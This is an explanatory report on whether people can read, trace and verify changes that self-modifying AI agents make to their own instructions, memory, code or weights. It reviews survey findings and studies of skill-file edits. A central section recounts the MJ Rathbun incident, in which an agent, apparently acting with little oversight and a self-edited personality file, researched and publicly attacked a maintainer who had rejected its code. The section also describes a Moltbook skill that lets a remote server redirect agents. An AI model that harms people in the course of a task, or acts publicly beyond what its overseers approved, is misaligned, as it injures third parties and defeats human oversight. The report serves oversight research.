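# Interpretability of self-modifying systems: whether people can read, trace and verify the changes

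## Reading, tracing and verifying changes: the three questions

A self-modifying system is an AI system that makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, program code or weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs. The idea is older than the working examples. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Ordinary products now modify themselves in far more modest ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, writes notes to itself as it works and reads them in later sessions, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* the feature is on by default. Anyone inspecting such a system has to find out what a change means, why it happened, and whether it had the intended effect and no others.

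The definition covers only lasting changes to the system itself. A chatbot that picks up a user's tone during a conversation and forgets it afterwards has not modified itself, and neither has a coding agent that repairs somebody's program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the repair changes the product, and only a retained lesson changes the agent. It also requires the lesson to improve later work before it calls an agent self-evolving. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the agent's own experience updates some reusable state and so changes what the agent does later. This looser test suits inspection better because it includes changes that made the agent worse, which a reviewer most needs to find.

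### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network, which takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing between calls. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback channels to this list. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold and writes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The probability that the agent takes a given action in a given situation depends on both. A self-modification is a lasting change to θ, Σ or both, made through the agent's own activity.

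A prompt is text that the model receives before it answers. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that an agent reads as standing instructions. A skill is a packaged procedure that the agent loads when it judges the procedure relevant. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes the usual form as a folder with a required SKILL.md file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents.

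The remaining terms come from software engineering. A diff is a line-by-line record of the additions and deletions in a file. A commit is a saved set of such changes, with an author, a time and a short message. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A regression is a task that worked before a change and fails after it.

### Text, code and weights

When an agent stores a change as text, a reviewer can open the file and read it. Claude Code's memory folder, for example, holds an index, MEMORY.md, and topic files with names like debugging.md, all of which the user can read, edit or delete. But the text the reviewer sees can differ from the text the model receives. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and it strips certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md files before passing them to the model.

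Code is harder to read than text, because a reviewer needs some training to follow its functions and settings. But it runs by fixed rules, so a reviewer who doubts a reading can execute the program and watch the intermediate steps. Some agents keep their changes as code, among them the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own source code. A workflow can be stored as text or as code, and a single skill folder can hold both. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a workflow written as a recipe, which influences the model only by being in its context, from the same workflow written as a graph of program calls, which determines what runs next.

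A reviewer can read almost nothing in a model's weights. The file is a very long list of numbers, as is a diff of two versions, and no line in either corresponds to "run the tests". Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, calls weight updates opaque and says that finding faults in them takes systematic evaluation. Weight updates are also awkward to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that if an agent retrieves a harmful document, somebody can delete the document. A bad lesson in the weights is not a separate item that can be deleted. The owner can restore an earlier copy of the model, but Zhou and colleagues note that this discards every other change made since then.

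### What current systems change

Zhou and colleagues catalogued 108 methods for self-evolving coding agents and sorted them by the main thing each one changes. Their categories do not exactly match the division into text, code and weights. "Assets" covers memory, skills and context, which are mostly text, but also tools, which are code. "Architecture" covers the harness's control code, the order of work and how teams of agents are organised.

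| Main component changed | All methods, 2023–2026 | Methods from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 51 | 37 |
| Architecture | 43 | 32 |
| Model parameters (weights) | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 108 | 75 |

The catalogue lists 75 methods from 2026 and 25 from the year before. Because it is curated and its count for 2026 stops during the third quarter, it is a better guide to where researchers are working than to how fast the field is growing. It still shows a clear lean away from changing weights, since 69 of the 75 methods from 2026 leave them unchanged or change them only secondarily.

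Products lean further toward retaining assets. Of the 14 that Zhou and colleagues list, 11 retain only assets and 3 change the architecture. None publicly documents a way to turn work in a user's repository into lasting changes to the deployed model's weights. Letta mentions a near exception, the model behind tab-completion in the code editor Cursor, which keeps learning from user feedback. But that model improves for all users at once, and no individual agent learns from its own work.

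Counts of methods and products do not show how many agents in daily use rewrite their own files. Fan and Lan collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files, linked to more than 20,000 repositories, which gives an idea of how much agent behaviour people now keep in prose, though humans will have written many of those files. The catalogues are not evidence of runaway improvement either. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that existing systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

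Zhou and colleagues recorded what evidence each of the 108 methods uses to build or select a change. Ninety-nine use the results of running code, and five use human judgments, such as review comments or a developer's corrections. In most of this research, then, a person who wants to understand a change has to examine it after it has been made.

### One added line

Suppose a coding agent at a small firm adds the line "Always run the tests before replying" to its own instruction file. This is among the least harmful changes a system could make to itself.

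Everyone at the firm can read the line, but they may disagree about what it commits the agent to. Reading a specification in the sense that matters means being able to predict from it what the agent will do in a case it does not mention. Here, the tests could mean the whole suite, which takes forty minutes, or only the handful near the relevant code. "Replying" might include answering a colleague who only wants to know what a function does. The line doesn't cover what should happen when the tests fail or when a project has none. An older line further up may also ask for quick answers, and Anthropic warns that when two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic advises writing instructions concrete enough to verify. Its own example, also about testing, is to name the test command and say "before committing" rather than "Test your changes".

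Tracing a change means finding out what caused the agent to make it. A diff shows which words changed, and a commit records when. Letta stores its agents' memory in git, the standard version-control program, so that every change gets a commit with an informative message. Suppose the message for a new rule reads "add testing rule after broken release". This helps, but the agent may have added the rule because a manager complained, because it generalized from one bad afternoon, or because it found the rule in a document that an outsider had put in the repository. These causes call for different responses, and the same message would fit all of them. Zhou and colleagues separate four moments in the life of a change, in which the agent observes something, proposes an update, adopts it, and later reuses it. A full trace connects all four. Chen and colleagues add that information often gains authority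 along the way, as an observation becomes evidence and evidence becomes an instruction. A remark in a log file can become a standing order without anyone having decided that it should, and the reviewer wants to find the step where that happened.

A further difficulty is that a model wrote the message, so the explanation it gives of the cause may be accurate or only plausible. Readers can't tell which from how fluent it is.

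Did the line have the intended effect, and no other? To check for the intended effect, one compares the agent's behavior with and without the line in the same situations. Zhou and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each possible next action. If the agent used to run the tests first 30% of the time and otherwise replied at once, and now runs them first 85% of the time, the distance is 0.55. A distance of zero would mean that the line had no effect on the agent's next action. The measure can also detect side effects, but only in situations that somebody thinks to test. When a colleague asks what a function does, for example, the line arguably should not change the agent's behavior at all, so a large distance there is a fault even if no task has failed.

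The second half of the claim, that the change has no other effect, is harder to verify. Zhou and colleagues recommend scoring the old and new agent on the same tasks with the same budget and reporting gains and losses separately. If d(c) is the new score minus the old score on task c, the acquisition rate G is the share of tasks with d(c) > 0, and the regression rate R is the share with d(c) < 0. Suppose the firm has 200 old tasks, and the agent with the new line solves 16 that it used to fail and fails 10 that it used to solve. G is then 8% and R is 5%. A headline score would show only the net gain of three percentage points, but somebody should look at the ten new failures. Even with this test, the firm can't establish that the line has no other effect, because that claim covers every situation the agent will ever meet and the firm has only 200 tasks.

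An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The firm may know what the line means but have no record of why it was added. Or it may be able to trace the line fully, from the broken release to the commit, while the agent ignores it in half its sessions because the file has grown long. Anthropic says that longer files reduce adherence and suggests staying under 200 lines. If the firm instead retrained the model until it ran the tests every time, a benchmark could confirm the behavior and measure its cost, but nobody could point to where in the weights the behavior is stored.

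### Two expectations

Many people who build or study these systems expect changes in text and code to stay readable and reversible. Letta, which sells a product on this basis, makes the case most plainly, saying that people can read what the agent has learned, compare versions, and roll back to an earlier one. Academic surveys agree in more measured terms. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and more reversible than changes to the model. Zhou and colleagues explain that a memory or a skill is a bounded file, so its owner can confine it to one repository, attach its source to it, and remove it without replacing the agent. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) presents a design based on this expectation. The model stays fixed, only the agent's rules may change, and a new rule becomes permanent only if it passes a check against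 evidence. The paper calls this design "model-agnostic, auditable, and reversible".

Deleting a change may not fully reverse it. *EvoUndo* (2026) observes that tests can show that a modification improves an agent without showing that anyone can remove its lasting effects. Suppose the firm deletes its line after a month, and by then the agent has written a script for running the tests, a few memory notes about which ones are slow, and a skill that assumes the script exists. All of these survive the deletion. Chen and colleagues, whose survey draws on 683 papers, found plenty of work on controlling what enters an agent's state but little evidence on repairing what later develops from it.

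However, reading the text is likely to tell a reviewer less than it seems to, because the text is only one input to the model and does not determine its behaviour. Fan and Lan hold that the active meaning of a skill also depends on the task, the model, the surrounding context, the tools, the permissions and the state of the work. They strictly separate the written specification, its interpretation at run time, the resulting performance and the outcome, so that nobody takes a description of behaviour as evidence of it. Anthropic says that Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and does not guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen, it recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. The firm could use a hook to run the tests before every commit. The rule would then be code and much easier to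 verify, although a hook that only runs the tests does not ensure that the agent interprets the results sensibly.

The two camps overlap. Ren and colleagues include the weights in their formula for behaviour, and Letta also describes an agent as weights plus context. The two views are compatible because the first concerns the record of changes and the second concerns conduct, but they differ on what a reviewer may conclude from reading the file. Reading the diff is a fair substitute for watching the agent work if the text determines most of what the agent does. If the text determines rather little, the agent can start behaving differently because the vendor has replaced the model, even when the firm has a flawless history of its instruction file and the file hasn't changed.

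## An agent that could edit its own personality file: the MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its anonymous operator later released the instruction file that set its personality. Anyone can read the file in two minutes, but the operator could not say how some of its lines had got there. The operator had also been switching the agent between models while it ran.

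### The rejected code and the post

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers. Outsiders offer changes by sending a pull request, which a maintainer merges or closes. On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun sent a pull request that replaced one array function with a faster one in three files. By the agent's own measurement, this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The request answered an issue labelled "Good first issue", and Willison (2026) wrote at the time that the request was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it.

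Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of blog posts, gives his reasons. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the load on its volunteers. He had also written up this issue so that a beginner could learn from it, which took longer than fixing it would have. The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to merge, whoever submitted it.

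The agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" within 30 to 40 minutes of the closure and linked to it from the closed request, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*. The post reviewed Shambaugh's contributions and attributed his decision to insecurity. Rathbun's second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), reads like an engineer's work log. It lists the commands the agent used to "research the target", and its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Later on 11 February, the agent published an apology acknowledging that it had broken the project's code of conduct.

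The operator came forward in the middle of the month. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes a "social experiment" in whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It scheduled its own reminders to check GitHub, and it had instructions to blog frequently so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

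The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. One sentence of the denial is missing a "not", presumably by mistake, so read literally it means the operator did tell the agent what to say. After the complaints, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The agent then ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why.

### How OpenClaw uses SOUL.md

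Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on a user's machine and connects it to messaging services. The agent's standing instructions are text files in a single folder. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, AGENTS.md holds operating rules, MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for periodic background check-ins, and SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and limits. OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's prompt on every turn, so an edit to SOUL.md can affect what the agent does next.

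The agent can edit its personality file with its ordinary file tools. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages this, ending with "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update it. The only safeguard is a line shortly before that, "If you change this file, tell the user". It works only if the model follows it, and the agent can rewrite it along with the rest of the file. The template doesn't require the user to see an edit before it takes effect.

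SOUL.md is also a small part of what the model reads. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on desktop tasks, captured an OpenClaw prompt of more than 33,000 characters. It listed 53 skills and ended with seven workspace files, including SOUL.md. OpenClaw's built-in text can conflict with a user's additions. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on a model for personal devices, reproduces an OpenClaw prompt whose safety section forbids manipulating anyone to expand access and tells the agent to pause and ask when instructions conflict. That copy dates from October. If Rathbun's prompt in February had similar wording, a campaign to shame a maintainer into merging code would arguably have broken one of its rules.

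### The default and the published file

Rathbun's published SOUL.md is fewer than 300 words of plain English. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary it is, since it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get models past their safety training.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
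| Opinions | "Have opinions" | "Have strong opinions"; "Don't stand down" |
| Public actions | Be careful with anything public; when in doubt, ask first | No such line |
| Limits | A "Boundaries" section with four rules | "Don't be an asshole", no leaking of private matters, and "Everything else is fair game" |
| Changes to the file | The agent may make them and should tell the user | The same |

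The default in the table comes from a copy stored in July 2026, so the wording may have been slightly different in February. But ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, an unofficial page stored on 11 February, already lists "Boundaries" as one of the template's six sections, and Shambaugh quoted several of the same default lines that week. If Rathbun's file began as the default, somebody or something removed the "Boundaries" section.

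OpenClaw's own *SOUL.md personality guide* suggests how that might have happened. It includes the "Molty prompt", which users can paste into their agent to have it rewrite its own SOUL.md. Six of Rathbun's lines match the prompt almost word for word, including those on brevity, swearing and not hedging. The prompt also tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could easily include a rule about asking before acting externally. The guide gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, and Rathbun's operator ended up asking for something close to it.

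The pronouns in two of the matching lines support this. Most of Rathbun's file addresses the agent as "you", but the line on calling things out reads "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", where "you" must be the user. The Molty prompt has the same sentence from the user's side: "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." The line on brevity switches pronouns too. A model that turned a user's request into its own words would produce this pattern. But the stored copy of the guide dates from May, three months after the incident, so it does not prove which text came first.

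The lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" are in neither the default prompt nor the Molty prompt. According to Shambaugh, they are also the two lines for which the operator could not say when they were added or edited. The second misspells "amendment", and Shambaugh thinks it sounds distinctly human. It is reasonable to guess that a person wrote it, since models rarely misspell common words, but a model can also copy a person's misspelling into a file.

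### Shambaugh's explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval. In that case, the operator may have written a combative personality into the file and then neglected it, or the agent may have drifted into one by repeatedly editing the file. Shambaugh does not estimate how likely each is, but he suspects a mixture, in which the operator supplied several lines and the agent revised and added others. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or approved it as it happened, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent.

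The evidence against a human author is fairly good. The pull request, the attack and the apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and long posts came too quickly for someone working by hand. The agent's prose has the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. But Shambaugh notes that no agent was known to have done this before, and he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

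Almost none of this evidence shows whether the agent acted alone or obeyed a one-line order. The operator could have typed "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds, and everything afterwards would look the same. The agent did say on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident, and it published a copy of its SOUL.md that matches the operator's apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator had access to the agent and its blog, so neither is independent evidence. Shambaugh adds that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling.

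The case that the operator ordered the agent to act is based mostly on the operator's own conduct. The operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists were behind it. His 75 to 20 estimate therefore depends heavily on how much one believes the operator's account.

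There is also evidence of self-editing, but it is weak. Many lines in SOUL.md read like machine-written prose, though the Molty prompt could account for most of them. The operator also said that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on and absorbed material there. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, shows how outside text can gain lasting influence over an agent. Joining the site involves installing a skill that has the agent add an entry to its HEARTBEAT.md. The agent then downloads a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step, so whoever controls the server can change what the agent does without access to the user's machine. But the entry goes into HEARTBEAT.md, and nobody has shown that anything from Moltbook reached Rathbun's SOUL.md.

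### The missing records

Four records would have settled most of this. A dated history of SOUL.md, with each edit tied to the session in which it occurred, could be compared with a complete log of the agent's tool calls to show whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. The log would contain every change the agent made with its write and edit tools, so a line with no matching call would probably be the operator's. A transcript of the operator's messages would show whether anyone ordered the attack. A log of the calls to the model, with the full prompt and the model's name, would show whether there was an agent at all and what input it had when it wrote.

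Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond its actions on GitHub. The operator may have had more logs but did not publish them. Each model provider would have seen only part of the activity, because the operator rotated between providers to keep any one of them from seeing all of it.

Keeping such records was practical at the time. In the same month, three agents in another experiment made 707 edits to their text files over 22 days, including 71 writes to MEMORY.md. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* dashboard (2026) shows these edits across 335 sessions. But even a full log of edits would not have shown why a line was added. For that, the operator would have needed a decision record, a note kept with each change that gives the problem, the evidence, the edit and the outcome.

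### Whether the file caused the post

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write such a post. But before the file was published, he had found it just as easy to explain the post from OpenClaw's default text. He imagined an owner who had added only a line about being a scientific coding specialist, and wrote that an indignant attack would be a "resourceful, opinionated way to respond" to rejection. Both adjectives come from the default text. If this mild file explains the post as well as the combative published one does, then the published file's fit with the post is weak evidence that the file caused it.

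A polite reply would also have been consistent with the file, which includes the line "Charm over cruelty" and an "Only Real Rule" that begins "Don't be an asshole". The agent seems to have attacked nobody else during its weeks on GitHub, so if the file stayed the same throughout, it was not enough by itself to cause an attack.

The model is another possible cause. The operator has not said publicly which one was running when the agent wrote the post, and models can respond quite differently to "Don't stand down". To separate the causes, somebody would have to replay the rejection many times on each model the operator used, with and without the combative lines, and count the hostile posts. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar comparison of behaviour on Moltbook, varying SOUL.md, the underlying model and the operating rules separately across thirteen OpenClaw agents. Outsiders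 can't run the test properly for Rathbun because they don't know the model or the rest of the prompt. The file probably made a hostile reply more likely, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether a careful reader would have foreseen it

Someone who read the file on 9 February could reasonably have expected a blunt agent that argued with maintainers, but would have had much less reason to expect one that looked up a volunteer's history and published an essay about his motives. Shambaugh quotes another blogger, Theahura, who knew the outcome and still called the file "a very tame configuration".

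The reader would also have needed to know that the agent had a public blog, that it had orders to post there often, and that its operator had told it to stop asking. None of this is in SOUL.md. "Push back when necessary" is harmless in an agent that can only talk to its owner, but it deserves closer review in one that can publish.

The most useful warning was that the file had no instruction to check before acting in public. A missing line is very hard to notice in a file that reads smoothly, but comparing the file with the default makes it obvious. A reviewer who had made that comparison and knew about the blog could reasonably have predicted that the agent would eventually publish something its operator would regret, though probably not this particular post.

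### Memory that grows through use

An investigator could at least compare Rathbun's SOUL.md with a known default, but an agent's memory has none, because it consists of whatever the agent writes down while working, and it keeps growing.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. One property it examines is provenance, meaning where a stored item came from, when, and how it was processed. The review finds that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or undoing its effects. According to the review, an agent that acts on a stored record relies on an origin and a level of authority that were fixed in the past and are "rarely re-examined". The review assesses a body of research and does not measure how many agents in use keep track of their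 sources.

Agents have to summarise their notes because space in the prompt is limited, and this makes the problem worse. OpenClaw, for example, cuts off any workspace file after 20,000 characters by default. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, yet still score well on tests of general recall. A developer who relies on such tests would not notice the loss.

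Rathbun's work log shows the process. Its account of the incident includes the pull request number, the maintainer's name and his reason for closing it, which was that the issue was meant for human contributors. Its list of lessons reduces this to "Gatekeeping is real" and "Don't accept discrimination quietly". Nobody has shown that these lessons went into the agent's MEMORY.md. If they had been added without the account, every later session would have begun with a general instruction to resist discrimination, and no sign that it came from one closed pull request on an issue set aside for beginners. The operator could have read the instruction and deleted it, but could not have judged from the file whether it was justified.

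Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent's storage should keep through every operation, one of which is preserving provenance. A summary would then have to carry references to the notes it replaced, and somebody would have to keep those notes. That takes up storage, but the references are short, and the old notes can stay out of the prompt until someone needs them.

### What OpenClaw records about edits now

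By late November 2026, the self-editing lines in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* had not changed. The agent may still update the file, and the user still depends on the agent to mention it. The advice on public actions did change. Under the older text, the agent was supposed to be careful with anything public and ask when in doubt. Now it is supposed to check before public actions "nobody asked for". The new wording is more exact, but it might not have covered Rathbun's post even if it had been in Rathbun's file, because the operator had asked for frequent blogging.

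OpenClaw's guide advises users who want a stable personality to keep its instructions "concise and versioned". It also warns against turning SOUL.md into a changelog, which is sensible because the model would have to read the log on every turn, so the history has to be kept elsewhere. Neither the guide nor the template describes an automatic record of edits, so users who rely on those two pages would have to set one up. They could use Git, but if the agent and its owner commit from the same account, Git alone will not show which of them wrote a line.

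## How much of an agent's behaviour its written instructions determine

MJ Rathbun's personality file was public and easy to read, but it was a poor guide to what the agent would do. A specification is complete to the extent that a reader can predict the system's behaviour from it, so this one was incomplete. Completeness also depends on the situation. The instruction "Run the tests before every commit" may let a reader predict very well what an agent does before a commit, but it doesn't help them predict how the agent answers a rude comment.

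One could test how completely a specification describes an agent by having someone use it to predict what the agent will do in a hundred situations, then running the agent. Some predictions would fail because the agent ignores parts of the specification. Others would fail because the agent does something the specification never mentions, such as publishing an essay about a volunteer. An owner can find ignored lines by deleting them and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes, but this doesn't reveal what the specification leaves out. Formal specifications have the same gap, since a proof about a zip library covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. A specification can also mention a situation without settling what the agent will do, for example when two rules conflict, which helps the reader about as little as not mentioning the situation at all.

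Researchers have measured ignored text fairly well, but they know much less about behaviour that the text leaves open.

### From a revised skill to a test request

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how editing a skill file changes what agents do. They drew 1,500 repositories from a public snapshot of SKILL.md files, apparently the one that Fan and Lan analysed, and rebuilt each file's history from git. They found 3,159 skills with at least two versions, and the text of 2,608 of these differed between the first and last versions.

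The edits between those versions are mostly small. The typical pair is two commits apart, and the median skill grew by 18 words. The edits added or deleted a rule or numbered step in 55% of the pairs and changed only prose in 14%. An AI agent or bot signed 37.6% of the commits, so agents wrote many of these changes to agents' instructions, though a signature doesn't show whether a person asked for the edit.

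To turn the edits into tests, Wang and colleagues searched for added lines that give an order and name something concrete, such as a command or a file path. For each line, a language model wrote a realistic user request that did not mention the line but could be handled correctly only by following it. The same model copied out the words that a compliant answer would have to contain. The researchers then gave each tested model the request under three conditions: with only the skill's name and description, with the old version of the skill, and with the new version. After filtering, they had 396 requests from 200 repositories.

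The scoring is simple. If a model passes the check in some share of its five attempts at a request, and E is the average of those shares over all requests, the effect of a revision is

ΔE = E(new) − E(old).

One of the skills, note-organizer, files a user's notes. Its first version, from January 2026, directed the agent to a folder of rule files. By March the maintainer had replaced that step with one containing the line "Must read: knowledge/projects/_index.md", which points to an index of current projects. The test request asked the agent to save a note about a marketing strategy in the correct project folder, and an answer passed if it contained the path of the index. Sixteen models each made five attempts per condition. None of the 80 attempts passed with only the skill's name and description, and none passed with the old version. With the new version, 43 of 80 passed.

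The zeros are unsurprising, because no model could guess an arbitrary file path, but they show how much a single missing line can matter. The 37 failures under the new version are more interesting, because the line was in the prompt and the answers still did not name the file. Some of those answers may have followed the rule in other words. Human annotators who checked a sample found that the word-matching test missed a fair number of compliant answers, especially under the new versions.

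### The effect of one added rule

Sixteen open-weight models answered the same 300 requests. On average, the share of passing answers rose from about 25% with the old skill to about 66% with the new one, a gain of 41 percentage points. Gains ranged from 34 to 45 points across models, and newer models did not gain detectably more than older ones from the same family. Five closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, gained between 42 and 45 points on a smaller set of requests. If answers were scored by the annotators' judgements instead of word matching, the average gain for the sixteen open-weight models would be about 52 points.

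A model can pass this kind of check by repeating a path it has just seen, so Wang and colleagues tested several altered versions of each skill on four of the models. Adding only the new rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of the full gain, while adding the same amount of unrelated text produced no detectable gain. Stating the rule scored 0.15 higher than a sentence that only named the path or command. The models were therefore responding partly to the instruction and partly to the new information in it.

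Most of the benefit comes from new information. The gain was between 0.51 and 0.66, depending on the model, when the old skill did not mention the command or path, but only 0.08 when it did, partly because models were already using that command or path most of the time.

Edits to prose or examples had almost no effect by comparison. On 154 requests built around a rule that the revision had left unchanged, such edits raised compliance with that rule by 0.017. This suggests that rewriting the text around a rule does little to strengthen or weaken it. Prose may still affect other things, such as tone, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a line like Rathbun's "Don't stand down".

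Wang and colleagues identified 55 rules for which at least half the models used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) without a detectable gain in compliance. The models mostly did what 27 of these rules required even without them, and did not do what the other 28 required, with or without them. Someone who read the skill file and expected the agent to follow all 55 would be right about the 27 and wrong about the 28. They could not tell from the wording which were which, because all 55 are clear orders of much the same kind.

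Adding a rule to a skill also has small effects on requests that don't need it. On 260 such requests, models used the rule's command or path 2 to 6 percentage points more often after it was added. Removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33, so an agent that tidies up its own instructions can lose behaviour that someone wanted to keep.

### Agents that choose what to read

Showing a model the whole skill overstates how much the text affects behaviour in practice, because in real tools an agent usually sees only a skill's name and description until it opens the file. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository where they could run commands and write files. An agent passed if it took the action that the new rule required.

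| Model running the agent | Name and description only | Old skill | New skill | Gain, skill in the prompt | Gain, agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% | +0.19 | +0.19 |

The average gain was 0.23 when the skill was in the prompt and 0.12 when the agents had to open the skill file themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain, while the three open models kept about 38% of theirs.

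Given only a name and a one-line description, Sonnet took the required action in 49% of runs. The rule was not in its instructions, so that behaviour must have come from the model's training, the request or clues in the repository. Providing the full text of the new skill raised the rate by 32 points, but Sonnet still did not take the action in 19% of runs.

The researchers also traced the steps at which agents failed to apply the rule. Qwen 3.5-27B opened the skill in 89% of runs, but the sandbox showed only the beginning and end of long files, so the new rule appeared in just 71% of those readings. Once Qwen had seen the rule, it acted on it 61% of the time. Together, these shares mean that Qwen saw the rule and acted on it in a little under 40% of runs. The truncation is specific to this sandbox, but Qwen's failure to act on a rule it had seen is not, since it acted on the rule at nearly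 the same rate, 62%, when the whole skill was in the prompt. Sonnet opened the skill about as often and acted on the rule in 88% of the runs in which it saw it. The same file therefore specifies Sonnet's behaviour more completely than Qwen's.

An agent can also take the required action and still do the job badly. Annotators judged the finished work of three of the agents without knowing which model or version had produced it. Final correctness rose by 0.10 on average. The rise was 0.13 for the two Qwen models and 0.06 for Sonnet, though Sonnet's margin of error includes zero.

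### How often a rule is needed

These gains were all measured on requests designed to need the rule. To estimate how often ordinary work needs it, Wang and colleagues sampled later commits that touched the skill's own files or the paths named in the rule, and had an annotator judge a subset. About 25% of the commits needed the rule, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%. If the rule has no effect on the other 75%, the average gain in compliance across these commits falls from 0.41 to about 0.10, and the gain in required actions from 0.23 to about 0.06. Work elsewhere in the repository presumably needs the rule even less often.

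The tests also covered only rules that a computer could check by matching words. This left 17% of the candidate rules and tended to exclude prohibitions, conditional rules and limits on permissions, the rules a safety reviewer would most want to know about. The models answered without extended reasoning, most were small, and the best are well behind the current frontier. Better models may follow such rules more reliably. Sonnet's results in the sandbox suggest this, but one model is weak evidence.

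Studies of whole instruction files at first appear to contradict this work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran several coding agents on two benchmarks of repository-level programming tasks and found that context files such as AGENTS.md do not significantly improve performance. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents under stricter conditions. It removed AGENTS.md from the workspace so that the agents could not read another copy, then either put the full text in the prompt or gave the agent a hint about where to look things up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists both studies under null or conflicting results.

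But Gloaguen and colleagues found from the agents' working logs that the agents followed the files' instructions well, and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result. The files did not change how many tasks the agents solved, but completeness depends on how the agents behaved. Someone who read the file could have predicted the extra testing, and would have been wrong only in expecting it to help the agents solve more tasks.

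The two teams' effect sizes are also compatible. If a rule raises final correctness by 0.10 on tasks that need it, and a quarter of tasks do, the average rise is 0.025, which could easily go undetected in a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. This calculation is rough because the teams used different files, agents and tasks.

Other parts of the harness can change an agent's behaviour while the instruction file stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, kept the model fixed across 35 releases of agent harnesses and found that token use per task rose by more than 70%, with no significant gain in tasks solved. Nobody could have predicted this increase from a project's AGENTS.md. To measure how much each part contributes, researchers have to change the parts one at a time, as the Agentic Harness Engineering project did with a harness that a model had rewritten.

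### Five models, one specification

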